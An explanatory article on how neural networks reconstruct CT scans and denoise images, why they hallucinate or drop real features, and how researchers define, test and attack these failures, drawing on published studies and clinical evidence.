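# Detecting adversarial and atypical artifacts in learned CT reconstruction and image denoising

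## How neural networks reconstruct CT scans and clean noisy images

A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through an object from many directions, a detector records how much radiation comes out on the far side, and a computer calculates a cross-sectional image of the object's interior from the readings. This last step, called reconstruction, used to rely on explicit formulas and optimisation routines. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to do all or part of it, and closely related networks remove noise from ordinary photographs. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026) describes deep-learning reconstruction as an emerging standard for low-dose scans. The networks produce clean images from poor data, but they can also hallucinate, meaning they add a realistic structure that the object lacks or remove one that it has. This may happen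 when someone has deliberately made a very slight change to the input, or when the scan contains something unlike the training examples. One proposed safeguard is an uncertainty map, a second image whose pixel scores should be high where the reconstruction may be wrong.

### What the scanner measures

An X-ray beam weakens as it passes through matter. If a source sends I₀ photons along a straight line, about I₀·e^(−s) of them reach the detector, where s is the material's attenuation added up along that line. Taking a logarithm recovers s, so each detector reading gives the sum of the image along one ray. The readings from a single angle form a projection, and the projections from all angles, stacked in order, form the sinogram. A small dense point appears in the sinogram as a sine curve.

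Now write the unknown pixel values as one long list x and the sinogram as another list y. Every reading is a weighted sum of the pixels that its ray crosses, so the whole scan comes down to

y = Ax + noise.

The matrix A is the forward operator. It has one row per ray and one column per pixel, and it depends only on the geometry of the scan. The noise comes mostly from the random arrival of photons. Brinkmann, Schönlieb and Biguri (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT*, give the usual approximation: after the logarithm, the variance of a reading is one divided by the expected photon count. A ray that crosses both shoulders arrives with few photons and gives a much noisier number than a ray through the lungs. (The equation is an idealisation in other ways too. Real X-ray beams mix many energies, for example, and the measurements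 are then no longer a linear function of the image.)

Denoising fits the same equation. A is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, and y is the image with noise added, so every pixel has its own measurement, though a noisy one. Because denoising and CT share this equation, Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020) study denoising alongside a hard CT problem in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*. They class denoising as well-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the answer.

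### Filtered back-projection and poor data

The oldest practical way to recover x from y is filtered back-projection (FBP). Back-projection alone spreads each reading evenly along its ray and adds up the results over all angles, which gives a recognisable but blurred image. Jin, McCann and colleagues (2016) show in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Inverse Problems in Imaging* that the blur scales detail at spatial frequency ω by 1/|ω|, so fine detail is weakened most. FBP cancels the blur by boosting each projection's frequencies in proportion to |ω| before back-projecting. This works very well with plentiful, clean data, but the boost also amplifies noise, much of which is fine-grained, so practical versions add some smoothing to limit it.

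Poor data come mainly from three kinds of scan. A low-dose scan uses fewer photons, which exposes the patient to less radiation but makes every reading noisier. A sparse-view scan measures from only a few directions, spread around the full circle, to reduce dose or scan time, and FBP then produces streaks across the image. A limited-angle scan misses a range of directions, usually because the source or the object cannot turn far enough, as in breast tomosynthesis, dental imaging and electron tomography. In the resulting image, edges fade or vanish if no ray runs along them, and shapes look stretched.

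*Benchmarking Learned Algorithms for Computed Tomography Image Reconstruction Tasks* (Kiss, Biguri and colleagues, 2024) uses real scans of laboratory samples that, according to sampling theory, need roughly 3,000 projections. The images got noticeably worse only once the number of projections fell by a factor of five or more, so the benchmark uses 360, 120 and 60. Its low-dose scans use a thirtieth of the normal tube current, and its limited-angle tasks cover 120, 90 or 60 degrees instead of the 180 that would in theory be enough.

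### What the measurements leave open

Missing views cause a different problem from noise because they allow different images to fit the same measurements exactly. Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 2. The images (1,1), (2,0) and (0,2) all fit this measurement. They differ by multiples of (1,−1), which adds to one pixel what it subtracts from the other and so leaves the sum unchanged.

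The null space of A is the set of all image changes v that leave the measurements unchanged, meaning Av = 0 and therefore A(x + v) = Ax. Its dimension is the number of pixels minus the number of independent measurements, which can be very large in sparse-view CT. Jin and colleagues reconstructed 512 × 512 images from as few as 50 views. At 729 readings per view, that gives 36,450 measurements for 262,144 pixels, so there are at least 225,694 independent ways to change the image without changing the measurements. In denoising, the null space contains only the zero change.

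Some image changes fall in a grey zone, where they alter the measurements too little to be detected above the noise. Brinkmann and colleagues identify these by measuring how far a change v moves the measurements in units of the noise. A higher dose shrinks the grey zone, but only new views or outside knowledge can help with changes in the null space, which don't affect the measurements at all.

A natural way to check a reconstruction is to test its data consistency by applying A to the image and measuring how closely the result matches y. All three two-pixel images match y exactly, so the check can't distinguish between them. It can only rule out images that contradict the data, and it can't correct a bad choice among the rest. *Methods for Few-View CT Image Reconstruction* (2024) warns that once an iterative algorithm has let a null-space component into the image, removing it is difficult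 and perhaps impossible.

Classical methods choose by a stated rule. The most common one minimises

½‖Ax − y‖² + λ·TV(x),

where the first term penalises disagreement with the data, TV(x) is the total variation, in its simplest form the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and the number λ sets the balance. In the two-pixel case TV is 0 for (1,1) and 2 for the others, so the method returns (1,1). If the object was really (2,0), that is wrong, but at least anyone can read off the rule why it happened. Total variation suits objects made of flat regions with sharp borders. It tends to wipe out fine texture.

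A network chooses an image based on what it learned from examples. *Learned Primal-dual Reconstruction* (Adler and Öktem, 2017) describes the usual training procedure in full. Developers collect pairs of measurements and true images, then adjust the network's parameters to make the average squared difference between its outputs and the true images as small as they can. If every training image with sum 2 was (2,0), the network will output (2,0). If half were (2,0) and half (0,2), the output with the smallest average squared error is (1,1), an image that never occurred in training. This averaging is one reason such networks often produce rather smooth images.

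### Where the network goes

**Post-processing.** The simplest method computes an FBP image and then cleans it with a network. Jin and colleagues' version, FBPConvNet, learns the difference between the FBP image and a good one. In sparse-view CT, that difference is mostly streaks. They apply FBP first because it accounts for the scanner's geometry; a network working from the raw sinogram would have to learn how to convert angles and offsets into rows and columns. The drawback is that the sinogram isn't used after the FBP step, so nothing forces the final image to agree with it.

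**Unrolled networks.** A classical iterative method compares the projections Ax of the current image x with the measured data y, corrects the image, applies a hand-written rule and repeats, often many times. An unrolled network runs a small, fixed number of these rounds, with trained components in place of the rule. In Adler and Öktem's Learned Primal-Dual, each round has one small network for the sinogram and another for the image, linked by A and back-projection, and the whole reconstruction needs only ten forward and back-projections. Using the measured data in every round encourages data consistency but does not guarantee it, because the last operation is a trained network whose output is not constrained to match the data.

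**Fully learned inversion.** Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Image reconstruction by domain transform manifold learning*, used no reconstruction formula. Their network, AUTOMAP, maps sensor readings directly to an image, so it has to learn even the scan geometry from examples. Their CT-style test used 180 angles, 185 rays per angle and images of 128 × 128 pixels, and linking every reading to every pixel takes about 546 million weights. A 512 × 512 slice with 1,000 views of 729 readings would take about 190 billion. A review, *Image Reconstruction* (2019), says AUTOMAP was limited to small images because it needs so much memory. Later CT networks such as iRadonMap keep the overall structure of filtered back-projection (FBP) and learn its steps, which takes far less memory.

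**Diffusion models** learn from good images alone. Developers add noise to the images and train the network to remove it. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps. For reconstruction, the algorithm also pushes the image towards agreement with y during these steps. Since the starting noise is random, a second run on the same sinogram gives a different image. An ideal diffusion model trained on the half-and-half examples above would return (2,0) on about half its runs and (0,2) on the rest, never their average. *DM4CT* (Shi, Pelt and Batenburg, 2026) compared ten diffusion methods and ran one of them ten times on a single real measurement. The ten images differed most near the edges of structures. The paper also found that methods which only nudge the image towards the data tend to leave more content in the null space than methods which enforce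 agreement in separate optimisation steps.

### Scores, and the problem of the true image

The two most widely used scores in the literature both compare a reconstruction with a reference image. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10·log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. It is measured in decibels (dB), and a gain of 6 dB means the typical pixel error has roughly halved. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and averages the results. Identical images have an SSIM of 1.

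Here are some of Kiss and colleagues' results, as PSNR in dB / SSIM:

| Method | Full data | Low dose | 120° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBP | 35.0 / 0.75 | 18.6 / 0.08 | 22.4 / 0.34 | 16.9 / 0.16 |
| Total variation | 34.3 / 0.77 | 32.0 / 0.68 | 26.4 / 0.59 | 22.8 / 0.47 |
| FBP + U-Net (post-processing) | 32.7 / 0.65 | 27.7 / 0.76 | 28.8 / 0.73 | 23.9 / 0.59 |
| Learned Primal-Dual (unrolled) | 33.3 / 0.84 | 32.7 / 0.83 | 31.2 / 0.83 | 28.1 / 0.77 |

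With full data, the networks don't improve PSNR. The unrolled network beats total variation by less than 1 dB at low dose and by more than 5 dB at 60 degrees. The advantage is largest when the measurements constrain the image least and the reconstruction depends most on the training examples.

This advantage has little to do with data consistency, as *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) shows. On simulated chest scans, total-variation images reached 31.6 dB when compared with the true image, while Learned Primal-Dual images reached 35.7 dB. When compared with the sinogram, both reached about 36.5 dB.

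The scores can also be misleading. If a 512 × 512 reconstruction is perfect except that it is missing a 5 × 5 pixel nodule, brighter than its surroundings by half the brightness range, its PSNR is about 46 dB, far better than anything in the table. More realistic images can also score lower. On medical images reconstructed from 20 mildly noisy views, Shi and colleagues' best diffusion method scored 27.9 dB, against 29.9 dB for a post-processing network that produced smoother images. The diffusion images had finer detail, but some of it was not in the reference. Kiss and colleagues caution that at 60 degrees, some methods with respectable scores looked about as bad as FBP.

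All of this assumes that the true image is known. In a simulation, the researcher starts from a known x, computes Ax, adds noise and gives the reconstruction method only the result, y. In a clinic, nobody knows x. A second scan at full dose would expose the patient to more radiation, the patient moves between scans, and manufacturers seldom give access to the raw measurements. Researchers therefore use the best reconstruction they can get as the reference. Jin and colleagues use FBP from the full set of views. Kiss and colleagues use an iterative reconstruction from a high-dose scan, and they acknowledge that this is a choice and that another reference would have changed their numbers.

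Comparing a network's output with the exact original image can reveal errors that a good-looking substitute would hide. In *Do CNNs solve the CT inverse problem?*, Sidky, Lorente and colleagues (2020) simulated sparse-view breast scans from known images and tested a published type of post-processing network on them. The network's outputs differed significantly from the known images, even those in the training set.

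## What a hallucination is and why missing data allows it

A hallucination is an error that a viewer would take for a real feature of the object. It can add a structure or remove one. Removals are easy to forget because nothing in the image looks odd. For example, the image may show clean, believable tissue where the lung has a nodule. A missed tumour can do as much harm as an invented one.

Streaks from missing views are also false, but they cross organs in straight lines and radiologists recognise them. Blur removes detail over a whole region, and the visibly poor image is a warning. Systematic bias shifts values in the same direction in every scan, for example by making calcium deposits slightly too dark, but doesn't add or remove anything. These categories overlap. Enough blur will erase a small nodule and leave what looks like normal tissue, and whether to call that blur or hallucination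 is mostly a matter of preference.

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) show in *The troublesome kernel* how much an artifact's realism matters. They added random noise to the data of two MRI networks. AUTOMAP's images filled with anatomically impossible patterns, and any practitioner would have rejected them. DeepMRI-net erased a feature, but its scan still looked ordinary.

A more exact definition comes from Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. Call the true image x, and let d be a change to it, which may add something or take something away. A method hallucinates d, at size η, if

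1. x + d is itself a plausible image, and
2. for a chosen set of noise patterns, the output made from the data of x stays within distance η of x + d and at least η away from x. For at least one of those patterns, the method must return x + d exactly.

Whether a detail counts as right or wrong depends on how one measures distance. A small detail barely changes an average over the whole image, so Iagaru and colleagues measure only inside the region containing the detail. They acknowledge that no single threshold perfectly separates right details from wrong ones.

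In one of their tests, the true image was a brain MRI scan with an altered detail that the network failed to reproduce. They took the network's first output as the false image x + d and ran the network again with fresh noise. In the region of the altered detail, every output was at least 90 times closer to the false image than to the true one. The network dropped the detail in the same way each time, so a detector that looks for variation between outputs can miss this kind of hallucination.

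### Errors the data could have corrected, and errors it could not

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) defines hallucinations by their cause instead of their appearance. To isolate the errors that come from the prior, meaning whatever a method assumes or has learned about what images look like, it splits every image into a part that the measurements determine and a part that they do not.

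The split uses the singular value decomposition of the forward operator A. This breaks an image into independent patterns and gives each one a gain, the factor by which the scanner passes that pattern on to the measurements. Dividing each measured pattern by its gain recovers it. If the gain is tiny, the division also blows up the noise, so the truncated pseudoinverse, written A⁺ here, recovers only the patterns with a reasonable gain and sets the rest to zero. Then

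x_meas = A⁺Ax and x_null = x − A⁺Ax.

The second part holds everything in the null space, plus the patterns too faint to recover reliably. Now let x̂ be a reconstruction from data y, and split it the same way. Bhadra and colleagues define two error images, which they call hallucination maps:

measurement map = x̂_meas − A⁺y

null map = 1(x̂_null) ⊙ (x̂_null − x_null)

Here 1(·) equals 1 at every pixel where x̂_null is not zero and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

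For example, suppose the two-pixel scanner that records only a sum measures the true image (2,0), so y = 2. The pseudoinverse splits the sum equally and gives A⁺y = (1,1), which leaves (1,−1) as the true null part.

| Reconstruction | Its measurement part | Its null part | Measurement map | Null map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | (1,1) | (1,−1) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| (3,1) | (2,2) | (1,−1) | (1,1) | (0,0) |
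| (0,2) | (1,1) | (−1,1) | (0,0) | (−2,2) |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |

The image (3,1) contradicts the data because its pixels add up to 4. The measurement map shows this error without the true image, and a method can correct it by enforcing data consistency. The image (0,2) fits the data exactly, so its error appears only in the null map. Computing that map requires the true image, because the formula contains x_null, which leaves no usable trace in y. In simulations, the null map can therefore show what a method got wrong and why, but it can't be used to detect errors in a hospital.

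In the last row of the table, the image (1,1) is wrong, yet both of its maps are zero. Bhadra and colleagues included the 1(·) factor because the pseudoinverse uses no prior and so, on their definition, cannot hallucinate. But the factor switches on abruptly. A reconstruction of (1.1, 0.9) is slightly nearer the truth than (1,1), yet its null map jumps to (−0.9, 0.9). If a reconstruction removes a real feature and leaves a null part of exactly zero, the definition does not count the removal, though a radiologist surely would.

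Bhadra and colleagues simulated MRI with a third of the usual data. They trained a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, on 2,500 scans of adult brains, and compared it with total variation and with an untrained network fitted to each scan separately. They also distorted the phase of the test data to imitate an error in the scanner model. One false structure then appeared in the images from all three methods. It showed up in the ordinary error map but not in the null map, because the distortion, not the prior, had caused it. The structure is therefore not a hallucination by their definition, though it may well be one by the definition based on appearance, which is what matters for diagnosis.

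Bias should be distinguished from hallucination. Bhadra and colleagues estimated bias by averaging the network's error over 100 simulated scans that had different random noise but the same phase distortion. The false structures caused by the distortion remained in the average. An error that recurs in every scan may therefore come from the prior, from a wrong scanner model or from both, and averaging can't be used to tell which.

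For full-size CT, even splitting an image into the two parts takes a lot of computation. With 50 views and a 512 × 512 image, as in Jin and colleagues' tests, A has about 9.6 billion entries. Although most are zero, a complete decomposition of A may be infeasible. Bhadra and colleagues point to iterative methods that compute the two parts without decomposing A fully.

### Miss it, invent it or be unstable

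The split locates the errors that data can't correct. Gottschling and colleagues explain why a good network should be expected to make them. Write R(y) for the image that a method returns from data y, and ‖·‖ for the size of an image or a set of measurements. Their argument has three premises:

1. **Two images look almost the same to the scanner.** The images are x and x + d, and ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ for some small number δ.
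2. **The method recovers the image with the detail.** Given the data of x + d, its output is within δ of x + d.
3. **The method is stable.** If its input changes by some amount, its output changes by at most L times that amount.

Now give the method data from the plain image x, with noise e no larger than δ. This input, Ax + e, differs from A(x + d) by e − Ad, which is at most 2δ in size. By stability the output moves by at most 2Lδ from what the method returns for x + d, and that was already within δ of x + d. So

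‖R(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ.

The image shows a detail d that the object does not have. With δ = 0.01, L = 5 and d of size 1, the output lies within 0.11 of the false image and at least 0.89 from the true one.

A method could instead be accurate on the plain image x. Then the same reasoning runs backwards, and data from x + d give something close to x, so the method misses the detail. If it is to recover both images to within 0.01, its two outputs must differ by at least 0.98 while the two noiseless inputs differ by at most 0.01, so it must amplify some change in the data about 98-fold. Small disturbances can then switch the detail on or off, which opens the door to adversarial artifacts. A method must therefore miss d, invent d or be unstable. (It can also split the difference and draw d at half strength, which is a bit of missing and a bit of inventing.)

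If d lies exactly in the null space, even an unstable method cannot reliably recover both x and x + d, because their noiseless data are identical. A deterministic method returns the same image for both. A diffusion model can return x on some runs and x + d on others, but some of those runs are wrong whichever object was scanned.

Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the effect in simulated CT with 50 equally spaced angles. They added the word "SIAM" to one image, in a form that barely affected the measurements, and trained a network to recover that image along with ordinary CT images. When they then gave the network data from the same image without the word, its reconstruction still contained "SIAM". A similar MRI test added two details to one brain image, a Mickey Mouse figure that lay in the null space and a thumb that strongly affected the measurements. Given data from the brain image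 without either detail, the network added the Mickey Mouse figure but correctly left out the thumb.

### Testing the premises

The conclusion follows from the premises, but real scanners and networks may not satisfy them. The most doubtful premise is that two *plausible* images produce the same scan data. There are hundreds of thousands of independent ways to change a 50-view CT image without changing its data, but perhaps every one of them, added to a real chest image, would produce something no radiologist would accept as a chest. A network that had learned what chests look like could then always rule out the wrong candidate. Gottschling and colleagues don't settle this, because they added their details by hand, including the text "SIAM" in an abdomen, which is not plausible anatomy.

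To address this objection, Iagaru and colleagues looked for natural examples. They searched more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI scans, for two images whose data differed by no more than noise under a scan that kept about an eighth of the data. They found none. Even for the closest pairs, a standard network recovered details that distinguished the two images.

So they built some by taking a detail from one scan, keeping only the part that the measurements can't register, and blending it into another scan. They added blood vessels, removed others, replaced a ventricle (one of the brain's fluid-filled spaces) and added a pineal cyst. The results looked realistic and gave almost the same data as the originals. The network's images showed none of the changes, so if the scan with the cyst had come from a real patient, the network's image would not have shown the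 cyst.

Much of a larger mass, however, did affect the measurements, and the remainder no longer looked much like the original mass. A method that stays consistent with the measurements therefore could not invent the original mass there.

This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A large change usually leaves some trace, while a small vessel or cyst may leave almost none. But Iagaru and colleagues pasted in the invisible part of a cyst, and the argument holds only if some real cysts look like that. Their failed search is weaker evidence than it seems, because 16,500 slices are very few compared with all possible brains. They did not repeat either test on CT, where sparse or limited views hide different details.

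The second premise, accuracy on the image with the detail, is much easier to satisfy. Training reduces error on the training images, so if some of those contain faint lesions, a successful network recovers them. Gottschling and colleagues prove that any stable method that does very well on a finite set of images will hallucinate, with high probability, on infinitely many larger collections that include that set. The proof constructs these collections by taking one image from the set and adding many versions of a nearly invisible detail to it. The method returns the original image each time, so the hallucinations in the proof are removals of detail. The theorem doesn't establish that any real population of patients resembles such a collection. They also prove that a hallucinating network always exists, but that proof uses a network that ignores its input and outputs the same image every time,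 so it gives no information about trained networks.

The theorem about sets of images shows that hallucination need not come from overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. The finite set can include all the test images too, so a network can pass every test its developers run and still hallucinate on a new patient's scan.

Developers want stability and can increase it by adding noise to the training data. Gottschling and colleagues trained three networks on the same MRI images with no noise, a little noise and a lot of noise. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the one trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable. Iagaru and colleagues warn that noisy training doesn't prevent hallucinations, because a very stable method must return the same reconstruction for images that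 produce similar scanner measurements.

According to Gottschling and colleagues, the argument mostly doesn't apply to classical methods when the scan suits the kind of image the method assumes. A method might assume, for example, that a few wavelets (small wave-shaped building blocks) describe the image well. With suitable measurements, two such images can't differ greatly and still produce nearly equal data, so the first premise fails. This holds only for objects that fit the assumption, which is why total variation still loses fine texture.

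The argument shows that hallucination is possible whenever a hidden, plausible detail exists, and that better training on the same measurements can't remove the possibility. A hospital can't use it to estimate whether hallucinations will occur in one in ten scans or one in a million.

### Hallucination without a null space

Denoising looks like a counterexample to the whole account. It has no null space in which a detail could hide, yet denoising networks hallucinate.

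*Developing and Evaluating Deep Neural Network-based Denoising for Nanoparticle TEM Images* (2021) documents a hallucination in images from a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin sample. In these images, an atomic column (a row of atoms seen end-on) looks like a small spot. The researchers simulated a nanoparticle, so they knew where every column was, then added the random noise of electron counting and ran a denoising network. The output had an extra atomic column on the particle's surface. In the noisy image, the noise had by chance formed a bright cluster near the centre of the false column, and this cluster looked like an atom in a place where atoms often are.

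Such clusters are unavoidable at low doses. If a patch of empty background receives 4 electrons on average and a patch with an atomic column receives 9, counting statistics imply that about 21 of every 1,000 empty patches will be at least as bright as a typical column. The denoiser can only use the surroundings and what it learned in training to distinguish these from patches that contain columns.

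Neither of the two theories above handles this case well. With A equal to the identity, Bhadra and colleagues' null map is zero everywhere, and their measurement map becomes x̂ − y, which is everything the denoiser changed, so it would flag all the noise that the network correctly removed. Gottschling and colleagues' inequality is also of little use here. Because Ad is now d, the detail can't be larger than δ, and an error bound of (1 + 2L)δ is too loose to distinguish x from x + d.

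Iagaru and colleagues' version still applies to denoising because it limits the noise instead of requiring a detail that is hidden from the measurements. If the noise can be as large as ε, then x and x + d can produce the same data whenever their noiseless measurements differ by less than 2ε. In denoising, this includes any d smaller than 2ε. They also tested the effect of noise on networks that enlarge blurred, low-resolution images of handwritten digits, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. A network trained without noise reconstructed the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits left out of training. Networks trained with noise sometimes turned one digit into another (a 4 came out as a 9), and more noise made this worse.

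Hallucinations can occur when the data don't determine which of two plausible images is the true one, for example because views are missing or the noise is heavy.

*Topaz-Denoise*, which presents a package for denoising electron microscopy images of frozen biological samples, warns that the package's output may carry traces of its training images. It advises against reconstructing molecular structures from denoised images. *From Conventional Image Processing to Artificial Intelligence in Electron Microscopy* (Nieto and Hamui, 2026) states more generally that no enhancement can guarantee the recovery of information that the microscope did not reliably record.

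### Lower calcium scores: hallucination or bias?

A case from commercial CT is harder to classify. Doctors estimate a patient's risk of heart disease partly from the calcium in the coronary arteries. The usual measure, the Agatston score, adds up the image areas above a fixed density and gives more weight to denser deposits. Park (2026) computed it three times for each of 113 patients, using images reconstructed with FBP, with a classical iterative method, and with GE's deep-learning method, TrueFidelity, at its high-strength setting.

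TrueFidelity gave significantly lower scores than FBP, by 14.5 points on average, but for about 95% of patients, the FBP score minus the TrueFidelity score fell anywhere between −52.1 and 81.1. The risk category was the same with both methods for 109 of the 113 patients and lower with TrueFidelity for the other four.

The average shift looks like bias. A fixed density threshold makes the score sensitive to smoothing, because slight dimming at the edge of a deposit drops pixels from the count even though the deposit remains. The iterative method's scores did not differ significantly from TrueFidelity's (p = 0.064), which fits this reading. This doesn't prove that the two agree, but if learned anatomy had caused the loss, TrueFidelity's scores should have differed more clearly from those of a method with no training.

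It's also unclear which score is right. Noise in an FBP image can push pixels over the threshold and inflate the score, so part of the 14.5 points may be FBP's error. Park's scans of a cardiac phantom, an artificial heart model, gave comparable scores with all methods. This supports the calibration but doesn't show how the methods score small, faint deposits in a moving heart.

The four patients who changed category are the most worrying cases, but their scores alone can't show whether the network hallucinated. If a score fell from 105 to 95 because a deposit looked slightly dimmer, the change is bias that happened to cross a category threshold. It would be a hallucination if a score fell from 3 to 0 because the network replaced the only deposit, a real one, with normal-looking artery. Telling these cases apart would require the images and independent evidence of the calcium. In either case,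 Park cautions against treating the methods as interchangeable, particularly for patients with little calcium or with scores near a category boundary.

### What the clinical evidence covers

Reviews from 2026 describe hallucination as a risk in CT but give little evidence on how often it harms patients. Qurashi warns that deep-learning reconstruction may suppress subtle findings or create structures that do not exist, chiefly at ultra-low doses or with strong settings. Evidence on diagnostic accuracy and patient outcomes is limited, and much of it comes from single hospitals or covers a single manufacturer's product. Qurashi selected the studies by judgement rather than by a fixed protocol, and acknowledges that favourable results may be over-represented, in which case the published record probably understates the failures.

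Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, cover CT, MRI, nuclear medicine, ultrasound and pathology. They use "hallucination" more broadly, for any coherent output that the image or the patient's clinical context doesn't support, so a wrong measurement in a written report counts too. Many of their numbers are for models that describe or answer questions about finished images, and these don't carry over to reconstruction, where the image itself may be wrong. They also find that researchers have tested remedies mostly on benchmarks, with little evidence from hospitals that use them.

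At least one clinical MRI study has counted new artifacts. Iagaru and colleagues quote its results for Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial deep-learning reconstruction, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and it matched or exceeded the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences (the separate series of images that make up an examination). However, 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts. Not all of these were hallucinations, and the faster scanning alone may have caused some of them. In two patients, though, the new features could have been mistaken for disease in the temporal lobes, on images that looked slightly better overall than the standard ones. The doctors could rule out lesions because other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed none.

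## False structures produced by adversarial perturbations

If two different images give nearly the same scan data, a method can distinguish them only by amplifying small differences in the data. An adversarial attack searches for the small input change that a given method amplifies most, or that makes it produce a particular feature. The resulting false structure is an adversarial artifact.

The idea of adversarial perturbations comes from image classification, where researchers have known since 2014 that an invisible change to a photograph can make a network assign it the wrong label. Reconstruction produces an image instead of a label, so the attacker must first decide which errors in the reconstructed image count as damage.

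### Four kinds of attack

As before, R(y) is a method's output for data y, and x is the true image. The perturbation is e.

An **untargeted** attack looks for the largest possible error, wherever it falls. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

maximise ‖R(Ax + e) − x‖₂ over e, subject to ‖e‖₂ ≤ η.

The norm ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares, so η limits the perturbation as a whole. Gandikota and colleagues start from noisy data y and maximise the distance from the unattacked output R(y), while allowing no reading to change by more than ε (‖e‖∞ ≤ ε).

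A **targeted** attack aims for a chosen picture t. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, use

minimise ‖m ⊙ (R(y + e) − t)‖₂² / ‖m‖₁ + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (R(y + e) − R(y))‖₂² / ‖1 − m‖₁, subject to ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε.

The mask m is 1 where the new structure should appear and 0 elsewhere, so ‖m‖₁ is the number of pixels in that region. The first term pulls the region towards the target, and the second keeps the rest of the image as it was.

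A **localized** attack changes one region without prescribing the result. Gandikota and colleagues use a classifier C that rates lung nodules as benign or malignant:

maximise E(C(crop(R(y + e))), c), subject to ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here c is the classifier's rating of the nodule in the clean reconstruction, and E is a loss that grows as the new rating moves away from c. The classifier is one trained to resist adversarial changes, because an ordinary classifier is easy to fool and its rating might flip while the nodule looked the same. A smooth mask confines the perturbation to the rays that pass through the nodule.

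A **universal** attack looks for a single perturbation that damages many scans:

maximise Σᵢ ‖R(yᵢ + e) − R(yᵢ)‖₂, subject to ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε.

Someone who has such a perturbation doesn't need to see a scan before attacking it.

The usual way to solve all four problems is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts with a small random perturbation, calculates how each reading affects the objective, takes a step in the most damaging direction, trims the result back to the size limit, and repeats for some number of rounds. The search may stop at a perturbation that is damaging but not the worst possible, so attackers usually restart several times and keep the most damaging result. A successful attack proves that damage of that size is possible, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it isn't. Calculating the effect of each reading also requires full access to the attacked method's inner workings.

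Even classical reconstruction methods, which use no neural network, have worst-case perturbations, because the error depends strongly on the perturbation's direction. Suppose a scanner passes 99 image patterns at full strength and one at a tenth of its strength, and the reconstruction divides each measured pattern by its gain. Noise of total size 0.1, spread evenly over the 100 patterns, puts 0.01 on each, and the error after the division is about 0.14. If an attacker puts the whole 0.1 on the weak pattern, the error is 1.

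### Which input the attacker changes

The simplest attack on a post-processing network directly changes the FBP image it receives. Most such changes could never come from a scanner. Sparse-view CT takes far fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so the images FBP can produce lie in a low-dimensional subspace of all possible images. A perturbation chosen pixel by pixel will almost certainly have a component outside that subspace, which no change in the measurements can produce. An attack on the sinogram avoids this problem because the perturbation passes through FBP like any other measurement error. In denoising, the two attacks are the same because the noisy image is the measurement.

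Perturbing the measurements is the physically realistic choice, but only up to a point, because scanner noise is random and not tailored to a particular network. Genzel and colleagues say that medical imaging typically has no adversary. An intruder who could edit a hospital's raw data could presumably edit the finished images too, and much more easily. Attacks on reconstruction are mainly useful as stress tests that look for the worst effect an error of a given size could have.

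### The first tests, in 2018 and 2020

In *Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography* (2018), Huang, Würfl and colleagues made what seems to be the first attempt to attack a reconstruction network. They simulated scans covering 120 degrees and trained a U-Net on 221 noise-free slices from 17 patients to remove the limited-angle artifacts. They then added an artificial lesion with a 3 mm radius to another patient's scan. The U-Net's image showed the lesion clearly, but the network reconstructed a cavity incorrectly where the limited-angle image was dark.

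In the next test, ordinary Poisson noise from photon counting made the lesion almost disappear and moved the patient's skin by up to 1 cm, though the skin still looked realistic. The network failed without an attacker because it had been trained on noise-free data. Retraining it with noise brought the lesion back, somewhat smoothed.

The attack perturbed the network's input image to make the output match the network's output for the same patient without the lesion. It heavily penalised changes in a 15 × 15 pixel patch around the lesion, because otherwise the search could have erased the lesion from the input. After 32 steps, the lesion was still visible in the input but missing from the output. A U-Net calculates each output pixel from a wide surrounding area, so changes outside the patch could remove the lesion from the output. The attack also worked on the retrained network.

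The test used one slice from one patient, and Huang and colleagues thought such perturbations unlikely in real clinical use. Genzel and colleagues add that the perturbation doesn't correspond to noise in the measurements, and that no method can robustly recover certain parts of the image in limited-angle CT. The test shows that training with noise can fix a network's sensitivity to noise but still leave it vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. It is unclear from this test whether another method would have kept the lesion.

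The subject became widely known in 2020, when Vegard Antun and colleagues published tests of six MRI and CT networks in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They tested how the networks handled tiny perturbations, inserted details and changed sampling rates. According to Physics World's *AI-reconstructed medical images can’t be trusted* (2020), perturbations too small to see led to severe artifacts, and Anders Hansen, who led the team, said they could make a new feature appear or an existing one vanish. Physics World lists patient movement, scanner noise and small anatomical differences as possible sources of tiny perturbations. But an attack can't show that these sources would cause the same artifacts, because it searches for harmful perturbations that might not arise by chance.

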